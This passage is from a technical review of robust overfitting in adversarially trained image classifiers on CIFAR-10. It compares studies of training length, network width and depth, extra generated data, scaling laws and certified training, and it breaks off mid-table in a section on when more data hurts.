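For the full training set at 8/255, they report that the error eventually decreases again, but they don't claim that it returns to its first minimum. The error doesn't rise at a budget of zero, rises and fully recovers at about 4/255, and rises more at 8/255, perhaps without ever fully recovering. This ordering agrees with Stephenson and Lee's noise model, but only qualitatively, because the wrong labels in their ResNet experiments are random and fixed, whereas an attack pushes each image towards particular classes and changes as the network learns.

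The sweep probably has the same weakness as the sweeps in shorter runs, because Dong, Liu and Shang likely tested each network at its own training budget. The harder test at larger budgets could then account for some of the growth. Their appendix lists a single test attack of 8/255, but they treat accuracy on clean images as the robust accuracy for a budget of zero. If they had tested at 8/255, a network trained on unaltered images would have misclassified almost everything, and its curve would be flat near 100% error.

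At 4/255, they also varied the number of attack steps used in training. This barely changed the curves, except for a tiny network with width factor 1/8. The last checkpoint in these runs had about the same robust test error as the best one, so comparing only those two would show no robust overfitting, even though the error had risen and recovered in between.

### What a constant learning rate leaves open

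These results conflict with the 1,000-epoch run of Wang, Li and colleagues, in which robust accuracy levelled off at the same constant learning rate and perturbation budget. They used a PreAct ResNet-18, but the architecture probably doesn't explain the difference, since Dong, Liu and Shang found double descent with it too.

Weight decay, which the usual recipe includes but Dong, Liu and Shang left out, could explain the conflict. Both kinds of ResNet normalise the outputs of their layers, so multiplying a layer's weights by ten leaves its normalised output unchanged. An update of a given size then has much less effect because it is smaller relative to the weights. Without weight decay, the weights tend to grow throughout training, which lowers the effective learning rate even when the nominal rate stays at 0.1. The network could then start to memorise perturbed images much as it does after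 a cut in the nominal rate. Running the same network for 1,000 epochs with and without weight decay would test this.

The late recovery is harder to interpret on the cyclic and cosine schedules than at a constant learning rate. Both schedules end with a learning rate close to zero, which can lower test error by itself, according to Xu and Zhang's analysis. Some of the fall in test error at the end of a cosine run may therefore come from the low learning rate rather than from double descent.

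A constant learning rate also changes the level of the first minimum. A run that stays at 0.1 lacks the sudden improvement that follows the first cut in the reference run. Even if its second minimum matched its first, the network might be less robust than one trained on the standard schedule with early stopping. The useful comparison is between the end of a very long run and the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch piecewise run, using the same network and test attack.

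### What a small training set leaves open

Dong, Liu and Shang used the 5,000-image subset to save computation. They tried different subset sizes and found that using more images makes the rise smaller without much changing the shape of the curve. This supports using the subset to study the direction of an effect, but the timing and depth of the second descent may differ on the full dataset.

A network with width factor 5 has 9.13 million parameters, or about 1,800 per image in the subset, compared with about 180 per image in the full training set. Memorising the subset should be much easier, so the network can get past interpolation at a perturbation budget where this would be hard with 50,000 images. A second descent at 4/255 on the subset therefore does not guarantee one on full CIFAR-10 within 1,000 epochs.

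Training on the subset also involves fewer weight updates per epoch, about 40 with batches of 128, compared with 391 on the full set. A thousand epochs on the subset therefore involve about as many updates as 100 epochs on the full set, but the network sees each image ten times as often. If the second descent depends on how often the network sees each image, runs on the two sets should reach it at a similar epoch. If it depends on the number of updates, the subset run should take more epochs.

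Dong, Liu and Shang also changed the optimiser for the subset, using Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, with a learning rate of 0.0001. They chose Adam for stability and observed double descent with both optimisers, so Adam probably did not cause it. However, because the optimisers differed, a difference between a subset run and a full run cannot be attributed to the number of images alone.

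### Very wide networks

*Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) presents a theory of very wide networks in which adversarial training eventually converges to the network that training without perturbations would have produced. The robustness gained earlier in training is therefore temporary.

The result assumes squared loss and a linearized network, an approximation whose outputs change in direct proportion to the change in the weights since initialisation. Very wide networks behave approximately like this. The linearized network's features are fixed at initialisation, and training only changes how they are weighted.

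A proof that training converges to a known end point does not rule out a second descent along the way. Stephenson and Lee's model is also linear, uses squared loss and converges to fixed weights, yet its test error can fall, rise and fall again during training.

The theory limits what a second descent could achieve. Networks trained without perturbations usually have almost no accuracy under an attack of 8/255. If adversarial training ends at such a network, robust test error must finish close to 100%, far above its early minimum. Any second descent would then be temporary, and the error would rise again with further training.

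Real networks have not come close to that end point. The Wide ResNet in the reference run still classified almost half of the attacked test images correctly after 200 epochs, and the error of Dong, Liu and Shang's network with width factor 5 was falling late in training, when the theory predicts that it should rise. One possible reason is that these networks are too narrow for the approximation to hold. They learn new features during training, which a linearized network cannot do. They also normally train with cross-entropy loss, which can still be reduced by raising confidence after every training image is classified correctly, whereas squared loss has a definite target for each output. Training for 1,000 epochs may also be too short to reach the regime that the theory describes.

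Measuring both robust test error and the similarity between an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one would help separate these possibilities. If the theory describes the late stage of real training, the two networks' predictions should grow more similar as robustness declines, which should not happen during a second descent.

### The cost of waiting

Each weight update with 10-step PGD takes ten forward and backward passes to build the perturbed images and one more to update the weights. A thousand epochs therefore cost as much as

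$$1{,}000 \times (10 + 1) = 11{,}000$$

epochs of ordinary training. A standard 200-epoch adversarial run costs 2,200. Running 1,000 epochs on the 5,000-image subset costs the equivalent of 1,100 ordinary epochs on the full dataset.

Two existing methods avoid the rise with less compute. Stopping the piecewise schedule around epoch 105, soon after its first cut, takes the compute of about 1,150 ordinary epochs, plus the evaluation of a few checkpoints. The corrected labels that Dong, Liu and Shang propose require training two networks for 160 epochs each, equivalent to about 3,500 ordinary epochs. When they extended training with these labels to 400 epochs, robust test accuracy held steady. Each method uses less than a third of the compute of a 1,000-epoch run, and neither depends on a recovery that may stop short of the first minimum.

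A weaker training attack would reduce the compute needed for a long run. With three PGD steps, 1,000 epochs would take about as much compute as 4,000 epochs of standard training. The experiments at 4/255 suggest that this might leave the curve almost unchanged, but the same may not be true at 8/255. A single step would take even less compute, but it would risk catastrophic overfitting, which would hide any second descent.

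## Wider and narrower networks

On CIFAR-10, widening the network clearly lowers robust test error, both at the best checkpoint and at the end of training. It does much less to reduce the gap between those two errors, which measures the robustness lost late in training, and over some range of widths it makes the gap larger.

### Wide ResNets up to width factor 20

Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets of many widths on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and the same training settings throughout. They give exact figures for width factor 10, the usual choice, and 20, the largest their hardware could run.

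| Width factor | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error | Best-to-final gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% | 7.0 |

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters. The lowest error falls by 1.4 points and the final error by 2.6, so the gap narrows by 1.2 points. Each row comes from a single run, so a change of that size could be noise. Early stopping reduces error more than the extra width does. The best checkpoint at width factor 10 has 5.6 points less error than the final checkpoint at width factor 20.

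Across the whole series, final robust test error shows double descent as width increases. It falls at first, then rises, then falls again beyond a width factor of about 5. But the lowest robust test error reached during training keeps falling as the networks widen.

The gap between the final and lowest error grows with width where the final error rises and the lowest error falls. At larger widths, both errors fall, and the gap shrinks only if the final error falls faster, as it does between width factors 10 and 20. Wider networks can therefore seem to overfit more or less depending on which widths someone compares.

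Yu, Han and colleagues also found mixed results when they compared two architectures. Under PGD, their Wide ResNet had a clearly smaller gap than their PreAct ResNet-18 in four of six settings and about the same gap in the other two, including CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The Wide ResNet is also deeper, so the differences can't be attributed to width alone.

Lee and Chung counted unlearned training images and found that a larger network learns more of the difficult ones before robust overfitting sets in. This helps to explain why the best checkpoint of a larger network is better than that of a smaller one.

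### Why a very narrow network has little to overfit

A network that can't fit the perturbed training images can show little robust overfitting. Rice and colleagues found that, at every width, robust training error was lower at the end of training than at the best checkpoint. Robust test error therefore rises by less than the robust generalization gap grows between those two points. That gap is normally already positive at the best checkpoint, because networks do better on images they have trained on, so the rise in test error can't exceed the generalization gap at the end of training.

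Suppose a narrow network finishes with 56% robust training error and 59% robust test error. Its test error can have risen by at most 3 points since its best checkpoint. If a wide network finishes with 12% training error and 53% test error, its test error could have risen by up to 41 points. The actual rise may be smaller, but only the wide network has room for a large one.

Strong regularization restricts a network in a similar way. Rice and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18s with four strengths of ℓ1 penalty, from 5·10⁻⁶ to 5·10⁻³. Robust overfitting was still clear with the two weaker penalties. With the two stronger ones, the training and test curves appeared to coincide, but the networks were much less robust. Strong ℓ2 penalties had the same effect.

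A best-to-final gap of zero in a very narrow network therefore probably means the network is underfitting. This is probably why error never rose in the smallest network that Dong, Liu and Shang trained for 1,000 epochs. Rice and colleagues describe the gap as significant at every width they tried, so a network has to be very small to show no gap.

### How width interacts with the perturbation budget

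A larger budget makes the training images harder to fit, and so does a narrower network. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, varied both and measured how much a network's predictions depend on the images it happened to train on. (They are a separate group from Yu, Han and colleagues.)

They split the training set into two halves, trained a network on each, and compared the networks' predictions on the same test images. Variance measures how much the predictions differ. Bias is the squared error minus the variance, so it reflects mistakes the networks share.

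Suppose a test image shows a ship, and there are only two classes. One network gives "ship" a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.4. The squared errors, summed over both classes, are 0.08 and 0.72, with a mean of 0.40. The estimated variance is half the squared distance between the two predictions, which is 0.16. Subtracting this from the mean error gives a bias of 0.24.

For a Wide ResNet with width factor 10 on CIFAR-10, bias grew steadily as the ℓ∞ budget increased from 0 to 20/255, and it made up most of the error. Variance grew at first, peaked near the budget at which robust training error first exceeded 2%, called the robust interpolation threshold, and then fell. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

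Yu, Yang and colleagues then fixed the perturbation budget at 8/255 and varied the width factor from 1 to 20. Bias fell as the network widened, though only slightly beyond a certain width. Variance rose until width factor 4, where the network reached the interpolation threshold, and then stayed about level. They state in their introduction that extra width reduces variance and not bias, but their detailed description of this experiment contradicts that.

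The threshold at width factor 4 applies to networks trained on only 25,000 images. Fitting all 50,000 takes more capacity, so the threshold in Rice and colleagues' series should come at a larger width. This agrees with their observation that final error starts to fall at about width factor 5, well before robust interpolation. The peak in final error therefore doesn't coincide with interpolation, although double descent in ordinary training might suggest that it would.

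The variance results support the idea that late training involves memorisation. When Yu, Yang and colleagues stopped training at epoch 100, variance fell and bias rose slightly. At small perturbation budgets, stopping early also lowered the overall squared error. Networks trained for longer therefore depended more on the particular images in their half of the data.

However, these measurements use unaltered test images. Under strong enough test attacks, variance fell steadily as the training budget grew, instead of peaking. The variance peak therefore can't directly explain why robust test error rises.

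The results suggest that the effect of the budget might depend on width. If the best-to-final gap shrinks at very large budgets because the network can no longer fit the training set, a wider network should keep overfitting at budgets where a narrower one stops. The peak that Wang, Li and colleagues found near 10/255 would then move to a larger budget in a wider network. Testing this would require best and final errors for a grid of widths and budgets, all measured under the same attack.

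### Depth and width at equal compute

Yu, Yang and colleagues suggested that extra depth might reduce bias more effectively than extra width. Huang, Lu and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, training hundreds of residual networks at a budget of 8/255.

The study's networks have three stages, each with its own number of residual blocks and its own width factor. The study trained networks with all 343 combinations of seven depths per stage and all 512 combinations of eight widths per stage. Kendall's rank correlation with robust accuracy was 0.56 for total depth and 0.22 for total width. Ignoring ties, the deeper network was more robust in about 78% of pairs, and the wider one in about 61%.

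Robustness also depended on where the extra capacity was added. The most robust networks had fewer blocks and narrower layers in the last stage than in the first two, while the least robust had most of their blocks in the last stage. A standard Wide ResNet gives all three stages the same number of blocks and the same width factor, so widening it also widens the last stage, where extra capacity seems to help least.

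Huang and colleagues then held the number of arithmetic operations per image fixed and traded width for depth. They measured depth by its share,

$$r_D = \frac{\sum_i D_i}{\sum_i D_i + \sum_i W_i},$$

where D_i is the number of blocks in stage i and W_i is its width factor. Robust accuracy rose until this share reached about 0.7, then fell rapidly.

The Wide ResNet in the reference run has four blocks and a width factor of 10 in each of its three stages, so its share is 12/42, or 0.29. A network with a share of 0.7 and about the same compute has 14, 14 and 7 blocks, with width factors of 5, 7 and 3. Networks built by this rule were about 2 points more robust than standard Wide ResNets, with about half as many parameters.

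With TRADES training, scaling up the standard design from 28 layers and width factor 10 to 70 layers and width factor 16 raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack only from 51.7% to 52.8%, although the larger network had seven times as many parameters. Part of the benefit that researchers attribute to larger networks may therefore depend on how the extra capacity is arranged.

Huang and colleagues report one robust accuracy for each network, so their comparison shows how robust each network is, but not whether deep, narrow networks have a smaller gap between their best and final robust accuracy. These size comparisons also include only convolutional networks. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, might respond differently to width and depth.

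### Wider networks are less stable at a fixed setting

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, argue that width also has a drawback. They point out that a network is robust on an image only if it classifies the unaltered image correctly and no perturbation within the budget changes its prediction. They call the share of images that meet the second condition perturbation stability. A network that predicts "ship" for every image has perfect stability but classifies only a tenth of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

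Their training objective has a separate term for each condition:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y) - L(\theta, x, y)\big].$$

The first term is the loss on the unaltered image. The second is the extra loss an attack can cause, weighted by λ. When λ = 1, the loss on the unaltered image cancels, leaving ordinary adversarial training. TRADES replaces the second term with a measure of how much an attack changes the predicted probabilities.

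Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with TRADES at several values of λ and tested them with 20-step PGD at 8/255. They ran each experiment three times. The last column below is stability minus robust accuracy, which approximates the share of images on which the network's prediction is wrong and the attack doesn't change it.

| Width factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy | Stable but wrong |
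|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 21.5% |
| 5 | 6 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 13.8% |
| 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 13.1% |
| 1 | 9 (best) | 73.8% | 71.9% | 48.0% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 12 (best) | 81.6% | 72.0% | 55.6% | 16.4% |
| 10 | 18 (best) | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 15.6% |

At λ = 6, stability falls as width increases, and robust accuracy stops improving after width factor 5. The drop from 54.5% to 54.2% is within the variation between runs. In plain adversarial training with λ = 1, the drop from width factor 5 to 10 was somewhat larger, from 50.9% to 50.1%. These comparisons are the evidence that extra width can hurt robustness. Increasing the width factor from 1 to 5 helped both methods considerably.

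The last column also makes the loss of stability look less worrying. Between width factors 1 and 10 at λ = 6, stability falls by 2.1 points, but the share of stable wrong answers falls by 8.4 points and the share of stable correct answers rises by 6.4. Much of the narrow network's stability therefore doesn't help, because it comes from inputs that the network misclassifies even without an attack.

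### Why stability falls, and whether λ can restore it

Wu and colleagues attribute the loss of stability to steeper gradients. If the loss can change by at most L per unit of distance near an image, an attack of size ε can raise it by at most εL. They prove that, for a fully connected network with H layers of width m, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input is at most of order

$$\sqrt{mH}.$$

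A tenfold increase in width therefore raises this upper limit by a factor of about 3.2, which allows steeper gradients but doesn't show that they occur.

The proof also requires the weights to stay very close to their starting values and the perturbation budget to be tiny. These two limits must add up to less than a small constant divided by H⁶(log m)³, and H⁶ is a million for a network with ten layers. The paper's measurements during TRADES training provide more direct evidence, since wider ResNets generally had larger gradients.

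Their remedy is to raise λ as the network gets wider. For TRADES, the best value rose from 9 at width factor 1 to 18 at width factor 10, and each tuned network had about 72% stability at the end. Tuning λ improved the widest network's robust accuracy by 2.3 points compared with λ = 6, and made it more robust than the tuned network with width factor 5. In plain adversarial training, the widest network did best at λ = 2, the highest value they tried, so the best value may be higher.

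The gain from a larger λ depends on the attack. In a retest of the widest network, raising λ from 6 to 18 improved accuracy by 2.1 points under PGD but by only 0.4 to 1.4 points under three other attacks.

Tuning λ manually on a wide network takes a lot of compute, so Wu and colleagues also adjust it automatically. They tune λ on a very narrow network and record the ratio of the loss on unaltered images to the extra loss from the attack. While training a wider network, they raise λ when this ratio is below the recorded value and lower it when the ratio is above. For width factor 10, this gave 56.5% robust accuracy with a final λ of 16.4. The whole process took 50 GPU hours, compared with 192 for manual tuning.

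These results show how robust the networks were but not how prone they were to overfitting, because Wu and colleagues used a training schedule designed to avoid it. They halved the learning rate after every epoch from epoch 75 onward, and ten halvings took it from 0.1 to below 0.0001. The weights could hardly change after that, so the schedule was a form of early stopping.

In separate runs with the original TRADES schedule, the late decline in robust accuracy came mainly from falling stability, not from worse accuracy on unaltered images. This matches the reference run of Rice and colleagues, where clean error fell while robust error rose. It does not establish that extra width makes the decline worse. Stability falls throughout training, even while robust accuracy is still improving, but the gap between the best and final checkpoints depends on the change after the best one. Recording stability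 at both checkpoints for each width would show how much of the gap it explains.

### An exact result for random features

Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, prove that extra parameters can increase robust test error in a simple model. The model is a two-layer network with N hidden units. The first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training chooses only the output weights. The task is to predict a number:

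$$y = \langle x, \beta \rangle + \xi, \qquad x \sim N(0, I_d), \quad \|\beta\|_2 = 1, \quad \xi \sim N(0, \tau^2).$$

The correct rule is therefore linear, with noise of variance τ². Each of the n training examples has d inputs, and the attacker can move each example by an ℓ2 distance of up to ε. The output weights minimise the squared error on the attacked training examples. The theorem describes the limit in which N, n and d grow in fixed proportion.

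In that limit, an attack adds nearly the same amount to the size of every error. Call this amount A. It is ε times the slope of the trained model. If s² is the mean squared error without an attack, the robust test error is

$$s^2 + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,sA + A^2.$$

For example, with s = 1 and A = 0.5, the attack roughly doubles the error, from 1 to 2.05. Hassani and Javanmard find the exact values of s and A by solving an optimisation problem with five variables. Extra hidden units can reduce s while making the model steeper, which raises A, so the error under attack can rise or fall.

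Without an attack, test error peaks when there are as many hidden units as training examples, then falls as units are added and is lowest with infinitely many. With attacks of up to ε = 0.5, three training examples per input dimension and no noise, robust error is lowest at a finite number of hidden units, still larger than the number of examples. Adding units beyond that number makes the model less robust. The peak moves to larger networks as ε grows, just as a larger budget makes robust interpolation harder for an image classifier. Simulations with 100 input dimensions and 300 examples matched the theory closely.

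Hassani and Javanmard report, to their surprise, that when ε is 1 or more, the trained model does worse at every size than a model that always predicts zero. A short calculation explains much of this. Without noise, the zero model has an error of 1. The correct rule has a slope of 1, so the attack moves its prediction by ε and its error is ε². Once ε reaches 1, the correct rule is no better than ignoring the input. The 8/255 attack on CIFAR-10 is far weaker in this sense, because trained networks still do much better than guessing, so the results for small ε are more relevant to image classifiers.

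The theoretical model may exaggerate the harm from extra units. Its correct rule is linear, so a modest number of hidden units can represent it. Image classifiers need more complicated rules and learn their own features, and in the experiments of Rice and colleagues both the best and final errors were still falling at width factor 20. The theorem describes a fully trained network, so it corresponds to the final error and does not predict a gap between the best and final errors.

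Hassani and Javanmard also discuss a result by other researchers that favours large networks. For certain kinds of data, a model with N parameters that fits all n training examples must have a slope of at least order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}}.$$

Doubling a network's width quadruples N and halves this minimum, so a wider network can fit the training set more smoothly. This is compatible with the upper limit of Wu and colleagues, which grows with width, because training may still produce a steeper solution even when smoother ones are available. The minimum doesn't apply to a network that doesn't fit every training image, which is one reason stopping before robust interpolation can produce a more robust network.

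## How more training data changes the effect of longer training

The declines described so far occur in networks trained on the same images hundreds of times. With enough extra images, longer training on CIFAR-10 improves robust test accuracy instead of reducing it, even over thousands of epochs.

### Long runs with 20 million extra images

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) got their extra images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step. They used no outside photographs, because the diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training set.

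The models were 28-layer Wide ResNets with width factor 10, trained with TRADES at 8/255, and a running average of their weights was kept. The best checkpoint was chosen using 1,024 held-out training images. The table gives robust test accuracy under AutoAttack. A negative gap means the final checkpoint was more robust than the chosen one.

| Generated images | Epochs | Best epoch | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Gap, points |
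|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 400 | 86 | 54.57% | 44.89% | 9.68 |
| none | 800 | 88 | 53.13% | 44.58% | 8.55 |
| 20 million | 400 | 370 | 63.69% | 63.84% | −0.15 |
| 20 million | 800 | 755 | 65.66% | 65.63% | 0.03 |
| 20 million | 1,200 | 1,154 | 66.31% | 66.60% | −0.29 |
| 20 million | 1,600 | 1,593 | 67.14% | 67.10% | 0.04 |
| 20 million | 2,000 | 1,978 | 67.22% | 67.17% | 0.05 |
| 20 million | 2,400 | 2,358 | 67.31% | 67.30% | 0.01 |

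Without generated images, robust accuracy peaked before epoch 90 whether the run lasted 400 or 800 epochs, then fell by 9 or 10 points. With 20 million generated images, the best checkpoint came in the last tenth of every run, and early stopping made almost no difference.

Wang, Pang and colleagues describe the shorter runs with generated data as underfitting, because the final checkpoint was slightly better than the one they selected. Those differences are weak evidence, since five repeats of a similar run had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. The comparison between runs is more convincing, as final accuracy was 3.5 points higher with 2,400 epochs than with 400, although going from 1,600 to 2,400 added only 0.2.

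### What an epoch means with a large pool

Each epoch in these runs uses 50,000 images, the size of the original CIFAR-10 training set, even when generated data makes the training set larger. An epoch therefore takes the same compute with or without generated data. In the runs with 20 million generated images, each epoch used 10,000 original images and 40,000 generated ones.

A 400-epoch run draws 16 million times from a pool of 20 million generated images. Because the draws are random and with replacement, about 45% of the pool never appears. Over 2,400 epochs, each generated image appears about five times on average, while each original image appears 480 times.

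Each original image appears more often in the run with generated data than in the 400-epoch run without it, where each appears 400 times and robust accuracy collapses. Repeating the original images hundreds of times is evidently not enough to cause a decline in robust accuracy when they make up only a fifth of the training data.

With batches of 2,048 images, the 2,400-epoch run makes about 59,000 weight updates, fewer than the 78,000 in the 200-epoch reference run of Rice and colleagues.

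### How much extra data is enough

In a second experiment, Wang, Pang and colleagues kept the training length at 400 epochs and varied only the number of generated images. Original images made up 30% of the training data in every run that used generated ones. The two columns of passes below, calculated from their figures, show how many times each distinct image appeared on average.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Passes by best epoch | Passes by end | AutoAttack accuracy, best → final | Gap, points |
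|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91 | 91 | 400 | 54.37% → 45.29% | 9.1 |
| 50,000 | 171 | 86 | 200 | 55.71% → 48.85% | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 91 | 133 | 58.85% → 53.42% | 5.4 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 73 | 80 | 59.91% → 59.11% | 0.8 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 36 | 36 | 62.76% → 62.77% | 0.0 |
| 1 million | 394 | 19 | 19 | 63.35% → 63.50% | −0.2 |
| 50 million | 395 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 64.53% → 64.51% | 0.0 |

The gap shrinks steadily as the pool grows and disappears by 500,000 generated images. In the three runs with the largest gaps, robust accuracy peaked after about 90 passes per image, although the epoch at which it peaked tripled. The run with 200,000 generated images ended after 80 passes, when a decline would only just be starting.

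This regularity is hard to explain by the learning rate alone. If the rate followed a single cosine curve from 0.2 to zero, it was about 0.18 at the first of those three peaks, 0.12 at the second and 0.05 at the third. The decline at 0.18 doesn't necessarily conflict with the flat accuracy that Wang, Li and colleagues saw at a constant 0.1. The network here is larger, and a batch of 512 images makes a given rate behave like a lower one, because the weights are updated less often for the same number of images.

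Extra data might therefore only postpone the decline. If the decline begins after 90 passes per image, it would start at around epoch 1,000 with 500,000 generated images and around epoch 36,000 with 20 million. Training for 36,000 epochs would take nearly three months on the four GPUs that Wang, Pang and colleagues used.

The other possibility is that robust accuracy never declines, because the network cannot fit so many perturbed images. They report that training accuracy falls as the pool of generated images grows, and suggest that the network lacks the capacity to use all the generated data. A 2,000-epoch run with 500,000 generated images would help decide between the two possibilities, since robust accuracy should fall in the second half of the run if the number of passes over the data is all that matters.

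### Wide swings with pseudo-labeled photographs

Rice and colleagues had tried extra data three years earlier, with a less clear result. They added 500,000 unlabeled photographs to CIFAR-10, labeled them with an ordinary classifier, and trained a PreAct ResNet-18. Robust test error reached a low of 40.2% but averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs. This 6.9-point rise looks like ordinary robust overfitting.

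They attribute it instead to large swings between epochs, which continued after robust training error had converged. The final figure varied by 4.32 points, about ten times as much as in the reference run. The lowest error was only 1.6 standard deviations below the final average. Under the assumptions used to estimate noise in the reference run, the lowest of ten readings from a flat curve would typically be about that far below the average, so noise could explain the gap without a steady decline in performance.

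Early stopping still helped in this experiment because it avoided the bad epochs. Combining it with the extra photographs was the only method Rice and colleagues tried that clearly beat early stopping alone.

With the same number of generated images, the final network in the later experiment was as good as the best one. The running average of the weights probably helped, but the network, loss and image source also differed.

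### Scaling laws for robust training

If longer training with new images keeps helping, researchers have to decide how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more images. To study this choice, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) carried out 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict test loss from network size and the amount of data.

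They trained eight Wide ResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million generated images. They used nearly every image only once when training each network. They also varied image quality, using seven sets of images with Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) from 35.5 to 1.65. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones, and a lower FID is better.

One of their three fits, with the constants filled in, is

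$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}.$$

Here L is the TRADES test loss at 8/255, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and F is their FID. The main constants come from a fit to 40 runs on the best set of images, and the two exponents on 1 + F come from a subsequent fit to three other sets. The formula also predicted the loss well on two sets left out of the fit.

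The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is a floor on the loss that depends only on image quality. By the paper's conversion from loss to accuracy under PGD, this floor limits accuracy to about 90% for perfect images, 84% at an FID of 1.65 and 76% at 6.79. Past a certain point, better images therefore help more than more images.

Image quality also affects how best to use extra compute. Bartoldson and colleagues made a separate fit for each set of images. For images with an FID of 1.76, they found that ten times the compute is best used to train a network 3.6 times as large on 2.7 times as many images. For their worst images, the best split is a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images, because additional poor images help less.

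### Why the earlier best network was too large

The most robust network of Wang, Pang and colleagues had 267 million parameters, trained for 2,000 epochs (100 million image draws) and reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack. For this network, the formula's network-size term is about 0.064 and its data term about 0.107, so more of the avoidable loss came from too little data than from too small a network. Adding 1% more images would have reduced the loss about 1.6 times as much as adding 1% more parameters, for the same increase in compute.

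Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so a smaller network can train on more images with the same compute. For that run's compute, the formula gives a best size of just under 100 million parameters. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million parameters that reached 71.59%.

The 0.9-point gain does not isolate the effect of network size, because the smaller network also trained on images from three generators instead of one, with a different share of original images. Still, all three of the paper's fits indicate that the earlier network was too large for its compute. The exact size matters less, since a network half the best size needs only about 10% more compute to reach the same loss.

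Their most robust network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images. Its 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack was the CIFAR-10 record in 2024, but later networks may have passed it since then.

These formulas cannot describe robust overfitting, because the predicted loss always falls as D grows. They apply to training in which the network sees each image about once, and do not show how many times images can safely be repeated. One of the other fits includes a term for what Bartoldson and colleagues call overfitting to low-quality images, but that term only makes the benefit of more data level off sooner.

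### Attacked images that no longer match their labels

The predicted ceiling of about 90% for perfect images may exist because attacks change what some test images show. Three members of the research team, along with GPT-4, classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of these "invalid", meaning they no longer clearly showed the labeled class. Some were ambiguous, while others looked like a different animal or vehicle.

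That is 7% of the CIFAR-10 test set, and it is direct evidence for part of Dong, Liu and Shang's label-noise account. The figure comes from very few raters and from attacks on an unusually robust network, and such attacks may change the visible content of an image more than attacks on weaker networks do. Bartoldson and colleagues also show a test image of a horse that can pass for a dog after the weaker 10-step PGD attack used in training. This suggests that training images can lose their labeled class too, but Bartoldson and colleagues do not measure how often that happens.

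Like real images, generated images may have labels that no longer suit them after the attack perturbs them. Yet with enough generated images, robust accuracy doesn't decline as training continues. If unsuitable labels cause robust overfitting, they probably do so only when the network trains on the same images often enough to memorise them.

### Extra epochs and extra data in certified training

*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) studied the role of data in networks with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. Every layer of these 1-Lipschitz networks is constrained so that the network's output never changes by more than its input does, measured in the ℓ2 norm. If the correct class outscores every other class by more than √2·ε, no perturbation of size ε can change the prediction. Certified robust accuracy is the share of images that meet this condition,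 so it does not depend on which attack is used.

They used a perturbation budget of 36/255 and usually trained for 3,000 epochs. More training data reliably improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and they conclude that the amount of data is the main factor. They also found that these networks can fit the training images robustly, so limited capacity does not explain their weaker results on test images. Too little training is also an unlikely explanation, given the number of epochs.

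A theorem in the same paper gives an extreme case where extra epochs cannot replace extra data. Each example has d features. The first d − 1 are each randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination of them. The last feature reveals the label but is so small that an attacker can erase it.

With 1,000 training examples, the theorem uses d = 17, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations, of which the training set covers at most 1.5%. An ordinary classifier can use the last feature alone and be right every time. A robust classifier needs the rule, and on combinations missing from the training set it does no better than chance on average. Its average robust accuracy is therefore below 51%, however many epochs it trains for. CIFAR-10 is far more regular, since similar images usually have the same label, but the example shows why repeating a small dataset may improve ordinary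 accuracy much more than robustness.

### When more data can hurt

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) argues that more data can also make an adversarially trained model worse on unaltered test inputs. In its one-dimensional example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input x is normally distributed with mean yμ and standard deviation σ. The model is a single weight w between −1 and 1, and its loss is −ywx, so a positive weight is correct.

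The effect of more training data depends on the perturbation budget ε. With a small ε, more data always helps. With ε slightly below μ, the test loss falls, rises and then falls again as the training set grows. With ε above μ, more data eventually hurts.

The second case depends on a mistake in their formula for the trained weight. Let u be the average of yx over the training set. Training under attack maximises

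$$wu - \varepsilon|w|,$$

so the best weight is 1 if u > ε, −1 if u < −ε and 0 in between. Min and colleagues use −1 instead of 0 when u lies between 0 and ε. With the correct weight, the double descent disappears and more data helps whenever ε is below μ. Their conclusion for ε above μ survives.

For example, take μ = 1 and σ = 2, as they do, with ε = 1.5. These are the expected losses with the corrected weight:

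| Training examples | Test loss without attack | Test loss under attack |
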